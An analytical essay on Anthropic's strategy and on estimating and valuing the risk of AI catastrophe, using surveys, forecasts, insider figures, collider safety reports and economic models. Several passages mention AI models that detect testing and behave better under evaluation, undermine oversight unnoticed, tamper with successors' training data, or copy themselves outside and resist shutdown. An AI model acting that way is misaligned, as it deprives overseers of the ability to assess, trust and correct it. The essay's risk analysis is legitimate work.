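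*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then planning to pause and spend its lead on safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have sped everybody up for years and gained only a few weeks of careful work at the end.

Rivals can also use the same excuse. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders signed it. If each of the five developers in the example continues because it expects the other four to, each may be right, and they can end up with a 20% risk even if all of them would prefer 2%.

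Anthropic's defenders can reply that some competitors do not want to slow down and would treat its pause as an opportunity. In that case, Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing alone, without making anyone safer. This is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause. It is also a reason to work hard for rules that bind everyone, which a company could do without staying at the frontier.

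Lobbying and coordination therefore belong among the alternatives. A company that stopped building stronger models could still sell its existing ones for a while, study them and spend its money pressing for a joint limit. The main objection is that governments listen to successful companies, and that a proposal to slow down is more convincing from a company that is winning. This is partly true, but the winner also has the most to gain from freezing the race. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Williams and Freund wrote earlier in the year that Anthropic's advocacy for stronger rules seemed to fall short of what its own argument required. Amodei's November essay went further and outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself.

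The claim to lower total risk is also nearly impossible to refute from inside the company, because nobody at Anthropic can observe what would have happened without it. If competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, its staff can credit its example, and if competitors ignore them, the staff can conclude that the world needs a careful developer even more. Amodei does say the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that condition wouldn't be met if safe AI were possible and Anthropic were making it less likely by speeding up the race.

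### Evidence that could test the claims about influence

Outsiders can't rerun history without Anthropic either, but they can look for effects that should appear if its claims are true.

Release dates are the easiest to observe. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held back its powerful Mythos model for four months for safety and had turned away companies controlled from China. Four months is a real sacrifice in this industry, but whether it lowered the total risk depends on what competitors did in the meantime. They could have used the delay to catch up, or felt less pressure to hurry. To find out, independent forecasters could predict competitors' release dates shortly before and after each Anthropic launch. If the predicted dates kept moving earlier after a launch, that would be evidence that launches speed up competitors.

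Imitation of safety practices can at least be counted. Anthropic published the first framework of its kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused the change, since pressure from regulators could have pushed all the companies in the same direction. It would be better evidence if other companies had adopted practices that no regulator was asking for, especially if their staff could confirm why. Still, CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

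Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the 11 frameworks should also blame it for some of that weakening, if it happens, because an example strong enough to raise competitors' standards should also be able to lower them.

The gap in capability between developers matters too. CA23's figure of less than a month is a forecast of the lead Anthropic will have when it needs one. If it is right, Anthropic looks highly replaceable, because a competitor would reach the same point a few weeks later. But Anthropic would also have little time to work on safety before others caught up, and its promise to delay when it is clearly ahead would rarely apply. A large gap would make that promise more valuable but the claim that others would build "nearly as fast" less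 believable. Anthropic can't assume a small gap when arguing that it is replaceable and a large one when arguing that its promise is valuable. Anyone measuring the gap would also need to allow for what competitors learn from Anthropic, since without its example they might take longer to reach the same point.

Anthropic's influence on laws may be the best evidence in its favour, because laws also bind developers that don't care about Anthropic's example. Safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to Williams and Freund. That is a substantial achievement, although legislators might have found another template without Anthropic's.

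The record since then is more mixed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company in July as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight, which counts against the claim that commercial success brings influence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei noted that the accord supported steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. The accord shows that competitors can coordinate on some safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence that they would coordinate on speed, since Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

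Anthropic's influence on legislation could also be harmful. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a draft AI bill leaked from the company was stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, and weaker in others. He thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A fair measurement would compare bills before and after Anthropic lobbied on them, counting both the protections it helped add and those it helped remove.

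## Estimating the probability of catastrophe

A developer needs a probability of catastrophe whatever baseline it chooses, and AGI has no accident record from which to estimate one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large trials to draw on. The paper argues that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in cost-benefit analysis, and that they are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

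Even so, the estimates for AI are unusually far apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual figures ranging from 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist) to below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI). A developer could cite an eminent person for almost any number, so its readers need to know how people arrive at these figures and what each method can support.

### Surveys of researchers

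The most widely quoted survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the question, they asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

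Five researchers who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same two averages, a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%. If one of the five is right and we have no idea which, the probability to use in an expected-value calculation is the mean. A developer that quoted the median would be reporting less than a third of that probability.

The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which a cost-benefit case should treat separately. At a February 2026 meeting of people who work on existential risk, one participant put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A developer that treated every answer to the question as a probability of eight billion deaths would overstate the loss.

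Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to how the survey framed its extinction questions. Critics worry that asking about extinction puts the idea in respondents' minds. Grace and colleagues gave different wordings to random groups of respondents, which helps to show how much a particular phrase matters but can't show what people would have said if nobody had raised the subject.

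Who answers matters at least as much. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the question before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not typical, and the organisers had also added a parenthesis to the question about AI development being "unimpeded".

Opinion may also be changing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* counts four rounds of its researcher survey between 2016 and 2024. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited, the median was at least 10%, though different people may have answered. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that policy view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

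In some recent surveys, "catastrophe" includes events much smaller than human extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so a developer can't use the 10% as the probability of extinction in a cost-benefit case.

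The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes its survey of national security practitioners, in which 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep American leadership in AI. A cost-benefit case has to make a similar comparison, but readers can infer little from the result about how high either number was.

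*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question that surveys had asked researchers. The models learned from what people have written, including reports of those surveys, so their answers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The surveys are evidence that many people who understand the technology take the danger seriously. They can't support a probability of 5%, because being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, and few respondents have any record of making such predictions.

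### Forecasting panels

Forecasting tournaments try to fix this by defining events precisely and recruiting some people with good forecasting records. The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey run from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute's panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments.

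The institute asked how likely AI was, in each of two scenarios, to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert answered as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
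|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A company that intends to build AGI soon is planning for something like the rapid scenario, so it should start from the right-hand column. By 2100 the columns differ by eight percentage points, which is a first guess at how much risk rapid progress adds for the industry as a whole. It is only a guess, because a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as having weaker governments or more international tension. Extinction would be less likely than the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

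In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

Forecasters still disagree when the outcome is precisely defined. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding people who answered zero.

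A good record on short-range questions also doesn't guarantee good forecasts on this subject. In 2025 the institute's panel of experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). AI did so in 2026. The experts must have put most of their probability on later years or on its not happening at all, though a 60% forecast of something that happens is not a mistake. Murphy and colleagues had noted that the panel expected far less than AI company leaders, who warned of imminent superintelligence, and on this question the leaders' expectations were closer to the truth.

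If the panel generally underestimates the pace of AI progress, its rapid scenario deserves more weight than its members would give it. We can't tell from events so far whether they also underestimate the danger in that scenario.

### Statements by insiders

The figures that alarmed the public in September 2026 came from people inside the companies. Hubinger gave his estimate of above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Fortune (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

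*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25% was for things going "really, really badly". These estimates cover different events, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

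Insiders deserve some extra credence because they have seen unreleased systems and know how the safety research is going, but they may be understating their fears in public. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's statement, wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, as VandeHei and Allen reported.

On the other hand, people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and colleagues can talk one another into being alarmed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was wrongly certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

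One person's estimate can also vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and has also put the existential threat above 50%. A person can honestly hold two such numbers if one comes from their own reasoning and the other allows for colleagues who disagree. A developer publishing a cost-benefit case would have to state which kind of estimate it used.

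Axios observed that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk is anywhere from 1% to 30% might say 10%, and so might someone whose detailed model gives 10%. The two estimates are equivalent in an expected-value calculation made today, but the first person could learn much more by waiting, so delay is more valuable in that case.

A company's cost-benefit case should address its own insiders' estimates, although these can't establish the probability of catastrophe. If its head of alignment research puts the probability above 10% and the case uses 0.1%, the company should publish both numbers and explain the difference.

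### Arguments for very high and very low figures

Surveys collect conclusions without the arguments a reader would need to judge them. The best-known case for a very high probability of catastrophe comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous.

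MIRI supports its first claim with facts about hardware and earlier systems. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human, without seeing any human games. This claim is the best supported part of the argument, and AI's recent results in mathematics have strengthened it. The argument depends mostly on the claims about goals and lethality. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and a company's success in training polite assistants may or may not carry over to one.

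We can write an argument like this as a product of conditional steps:

P(extinction) = P(people build superintelligence) × P(it pursues goals, if they build it) × P(the goals are wrong, if it pursues any) × P(everyone dies, if they are wrong).

Assigning each step a probability of 95% gives a final probability of 81%, while 50% gives 6% and 20% gives 0.16%. So modest disagreements about each step can produce most of the large disagreement about the final probability.

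The method has two well-known traps. First, the probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A person might think there is a good chance of stopping a typical misbehaving AI, but should be less hopeful about one that is already far more capable than the people trying to stop it. Second, multiplying the steps gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Terrorists who used AI to make a pathogen would not need the AI to have goals, so the estimates for other routes have to be added.

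MIRI's conclusion is also conditional. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and argues that governments could avert this with a sufficiently aggressive policy. A developer could accept this argument and reply that its methods will be much better by the time it builds superintelligence. It would need evidence for that claim, and Hubinger's remark about the missing plan counts against it.

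The low estimates are also based on an identifiable argument. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Killing everybody is very hard. People live on every continent and in many remote places, and no war or plague has come close to wiping them out. Big changes also tend to arrive more slowly than enthusiasts expect, which leaves time to react. Forecasters who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

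This is a strong argument against extinction in the next few years from systems like today's. It is weaker if a capable system could hide its abilities until it was ready to act, because then the small disasters might never come. Warnings also don't always produce binding rules. After AI agents attacked outside targets in 2026, six American companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, but it was voluntary.

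### Why ratings of present models don't give the risk of building AGI

Company risk ratings look more reassuring than these estimates. Anthropic rates the risk from its models as "low", and Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams. A low present risk is consistent with his estimate for the next decade.

Suppose a company releases one new model a year for ten years. The first has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance doubles with each release, so that the tenth model has a 5% chance. If *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ are the risks of the ten models, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

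1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*₁₀),

or about 10%. The company could accurately call its first few models "very low" risk, while an employee who expected the doubling to continue could accurately put the decade's risk at 10%. About half of the total comes from a model that doesn't exist when the early ratings appear.

A reader can't calculate the total risk by adding up the ratings for individual models, even when the ratings include numbers. If all ten models share a hidden flaw, they will tend to fail together, so treating their risks as independent overstates the total. The sum can also be too low. For example, Anthropic considers the danger that a model might tamper with its successors' training data, which would create a risk that appears only in later systems. One company's ratings also leave out the risk from other companies' models.

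The ratings may also become less reliable as the models become more dangerous. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, The Straits Times, 2026). A model that can tell it is being tested, and has a reason to appear safe, could behave better in the test than after release. Anthropic also warned that models sometimes develop abilities that nobody discovers until after release.

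A developer that wants to justify building AGI has to forecast the risk of systems it has not yet built. It can start from its ratings, but it needs to explain how and why it expects the risk to change with each generation.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

The chance of a mistake in the reasoning outweighed Fouchier's tiny estimate for his laboratory, and it can do the same to any argument that a risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set this out in a short formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

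P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The risk from flawed reasoning is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. This makes up nearly all of the total risk, which is about 10,000 times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues give an example with only a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the risk is still about one in a million.

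Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The paper also separates three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

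In general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report says, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubt lowers very high estimates. If we give the sceptics' 0.12% a 10% chance of resting on a bad argument, and suppose a 10% risk in that case, their figure rises to 1.1%. If we give an estimate of 95% the same chance of being unsound, and suppose a 5% risk in that case, it falls to 86%. The two sides are still very far apart, so the formula can't replace the debate between them.

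Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since no argument that doing so is safe is certain either. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. AGI is different because MIRI and others have described ways it could kill people, and few sceptics think these are as implausible as a pencil destroying the world.

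### The collider safety reports

Physicists have already published arguments that an experiment would not destroy the Earth. Before and after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, critics feared that colliding particles might create a kind of matter that converted everything it touched into more of itself. Later they worried that the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, might make a black hole.

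The physicists' main defence was that cosmic rays constantly hit the Moon and the stars, often with far more energy than any machine can produce, and the Moon and the stars are still there. An influential analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk from RHIC below one in 500 million for each year of operation.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to bound. The broader argument from cosmic rays did have a gap. Even if the laws of nature allowed planets to be destroyed this way, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five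 years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

The black-hole report for CERN, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, was better designed because each of its three arguments partly compensates for a failure in the others. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to behave in a way that posed a danger unique to colliders, and that the survival of very dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases.

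The report gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists had never published one for a black-hole disaster, although Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is that reliable. If there were a one in a billion chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

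Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the CERN report. They calculated that if the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report's argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, which nobody had shown. CERN went ahead and no disaster followed, but both the physicists and their critics would have thought that by far the most likely result.

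The precedent is partly encouraging because scientists wrote down an argument about extinction, outsiders found a serious flaw in it, and the argument improved. An AI developer could also copy its layered structure by arguing separately that its model could not cause a catastrophe, that it is not inclined to, and that people would catch it if it tried.

But as with the precautions in Fouchier's laboratory, the layers would reduce the risk much less if they could all fail together. Many of the claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report depend on the same claim, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight unnoticed. A model that could do this might look incapable and harmless while avoiding detection, in which case all three layers would fail at once.

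AGI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. No natural process has been producing similar minds for billions of years, so there is no record of the results to examine. The nearest natural case is the arrival of human intelligence, which happened once, differed from AI in many ways, and went badly for many other species. Developers have years of experience with weaker AI systems, but that is like having run a collider only at low energies. Without cosmic rays, physicists could not have used a safe record at low energies to show that much higher energies were safe.

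### An estimate that a developer could publish

A developer therefore has no single probability it can trust, but it could still publish figures that are much more useful than a verbal description of the risk. The examples below use invented numbers to show what these could look like.

| Part of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and date | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people by 2050; a separate figure for extinction |
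| Condition | Several companies build AGI by 2030; a second estimate assumes a joint ten-year delay |
| Range | 1% to 25%, with a mean of 8% |
| Sources | An outside forecasting panel, a confidential survey of all technical staff, and a written argument with its estimated chance of being flawed |
| Dissent | The head of alignment research says 20% and an outside sceptic says 0.2%, each with reasons |
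| Near-term predictions | Ten events that could happen within two years, with a probability for each from the company and both dissenters |

The second estimate under "Condition" shows the difference that building now would make. The dissents guard against a company choosing the advisers it likes. Ord and colleagues suggest going further by splitting the work between an assessment team and a "red team" that tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other in turn. They also recommend having others repeat the calculations independently, and checking whether a risk model predicts the right number of smaller accidents.

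That last idea is practical for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that year. A developer could publish its own figure for the same event. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked sooner. In spring 2026, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey.

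Near-term events are most useful for updating the estimate when the two sides disagree about how likely those events are. Suppose a reader thinks the concerned group, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%, are equally likely to be right. The reader's own estimate is then about 10%. Suppose also that the concerned group sees a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 5% chance, that by the end of 2027 an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and run for a month despite efforts to stop it. The reader's estimate should rise to about 18% if this happens and fall to about 8% if it doesn't.

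Such events are hard to find because both sides could explain most near-term outcomes as consistent with their own views. The institute developed a way to rate near-term questions by how much their answers should change a forecast of extinction by 2100. In the study with 22 participants, one of the best questions that would be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

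Scoring would show whether a developer understood its technology well enough for its longer-term forecasts to deserve attention, though the public still couldn't tell from the scores whether 1% or 20% was right. If a company gave a 2% chance to its agents breaking into outside systems, and then had to report four break-ins in a summer, it should expect people to distrust its 2% estimate for something worse.

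## Valuing growth, longer lives and catastrophe over time

A developer that put the probability of catastrophe at 8% would still have to say whether that is too high. The answer depends on how much better life would be if AGI went well, and how that improvement compares with everyone dying. Economists make this comparison with a utility function, which converts a person's yearly consumption into a measure of how good that year is. If death counts as zero, both outcomes can be measured on the same scale.

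### A gamble on growth

In the best-known version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes and has to decide when to stop. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1%. He chose 10% to be generous to AI, since the American economy has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years.

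The comparison requires a price for a year of life. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year when spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. The first year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing 600%, an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so the society should go ahead. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and the society should never switch the AI on.

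As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so the price of a year of life rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, written here as η (Jones calls it γ). Each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2 if η is 1, by 4 if η is 2 and by 8 if η is 3. Setting today's consumption *c* at 1, and choosing the constants so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, gives

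*u*(*c*) = 6 + log *c* if η = 1, and *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c* if η = 2.

The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction each year then equals the gain from 10% annual growth. With η at 1, the logarithmic case, it should stop after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% cumulative risk of extinction. With η at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. With η at 3, the cumulative risk is 2%.

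So the acceptable risk falls from one in three to one in 25 when η rises from 1 to 2. Most estimates of η based on people's choices about things like saving and insurance are above 1, which favours the cautious answers. But nobody knows whether the same number describes how people feel, or ought to feel, about extinction.

The answer also differs between people. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. The first person should accept 10% growth at a 1% risk, and the second should refuse it.

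### Why longer lives count for so much

In a second version, Jones considers a single gamble. The AI either kills everyone at once or makes people richer, by permanently raising growth from 2% to 10% or even by making consumption infinite overnight. It may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction at which the gamble is worth taking.

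| If the AI doesn't kill everyone, it brings | η = 1.01 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite wealth justifies surprisingly little risk in the middle column because utility can't rise above 7, and people already have 6. If the alternative were an economy that never grew, reaching 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain, which halves the acceptable risk to one in 14 on Jones's figures.

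The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. An extra year of life is worth at least 6 units no matter how rich people are, and years of life are also what extinction takes away. In Jones's formula with η at 2, halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, more than three times what infinite wealth alone would justify.

Longer lives are the strongest economic argument for accepting a large risk, but the argument depends on AI slowing ageing itself. Demographers have estimated that abolishing cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because many of the people saved would be old enough to die of something else soon afterwards. In Jones's formula, that gain of about 4% would by itself justify a risk of about 2%.

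The table also compares building the AI now with never building it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and half the death rate, and building it today carries a 20% risk. With η at 2 the gamble passes, because 20% is below 29%. But waiting ten years would be better still if it brought the risk below about 17%, even after counting the people who would die in the meantime. (Bostrom has written a paper on this question of timing.)

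### What the value of a statistical life can and can't do

The $10 million figure, which economists call the value of a statistical life, comes from how people value small risks and doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for that amount. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with a one in 10,000 chance of killing them that year, their employer pays an extra $10 million for one expected death.

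Scaling that price up in proportion to the risk soon gives impossible answers for large risks. The table shows the share of yearly consumption an average American would give up, for life, to remove a one-off risk of death. The middle column multiplies the risk by six, and the right-hand column uses the utility function with η at 2.

| Risk removed | By multiplication | By the utility function |
|---|---|---|
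| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

The methods agree at 1% but not at 10%. Nobody can give up 300% of what they consume. Pricing every American life at $10 million has the same problem, because the total, $3.4 quadrillion, is more than 100 years of the country's output.

The $3.4 quadrillion figure is therefore more than people could pay, but it probably understates what extinction would destroy, because it relies on a price for individual deaths in a world that carries on afterward, and it leaves out anyone not yet born.

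Jones's method doesn't fully avoid this problem. It treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each person faces the same odds. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse, and adopting that view would lower the acceptable risks. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, mention an evolutionary reason for this view. A population can replace members who die separately by having children, but it can't recover if everyone dies together, so evolution should have favoured more caution about shared risks.

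The value of a statistical life is still useful for measuring how people trade money against small risks today, and Jones uses it that way. But a developer shouldn't multiply it by eight billion and present the result as the cost of extinction.

### A much more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner reach far lower acceptable risks than Jones. They start with four questions. Does AI arrive that outperforms people at all economically valuable work? Does it take over society's main decisions, perhaps because competition pushes people to hand them over? Does it have the wrong goals? If its goals are right at first, will it resist correction when they later turn out to be mistaken? If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of "yes", each assuming the earlier steps that lead to it, then

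P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Setting all four at 50% gives 19%. Doom here includes permanent human disempowerment, though the welfare calculation treats it as extinction.

Growiec and Prettner expect growth of 20% to 30% a year only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, a developer that promises to keep people in charge can't also count the gains from growth that fast.

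They then imagine a benevolent planner who can raise growth from 1.75% to 30% by accepting some immediate risk of extinction. With future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if η is 1, 0.28% if η is 1.5 (their preferred value), and about one in 87,000 if η is 2.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value they assign to life. Their formula treats a year at bare subsistence as no better than being dead, and their published results fit a present level of consumption about 47,000 times subsistence. With η at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Changing only this value to Jones's six raises the acceptable risk in their calculation from 0.28% to about 16%. They call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but their tables vary growth, discounting and curvature without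 separately varying the value of a year of life.

Their other main result holds up better. With η at 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. The sacrifice is less absurd than it sounds because, in an economy growing at 30% a year, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be only about seven years behind everyone else, though the first few years would be terrible.

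### How much to spend on safety

The calculation behind that payment assumes that money can remove the whole risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will be built and asks what spending would achieve. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

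In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people already alive.

He also ran the calculation ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs. It is zero when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were one-fifth as effective.

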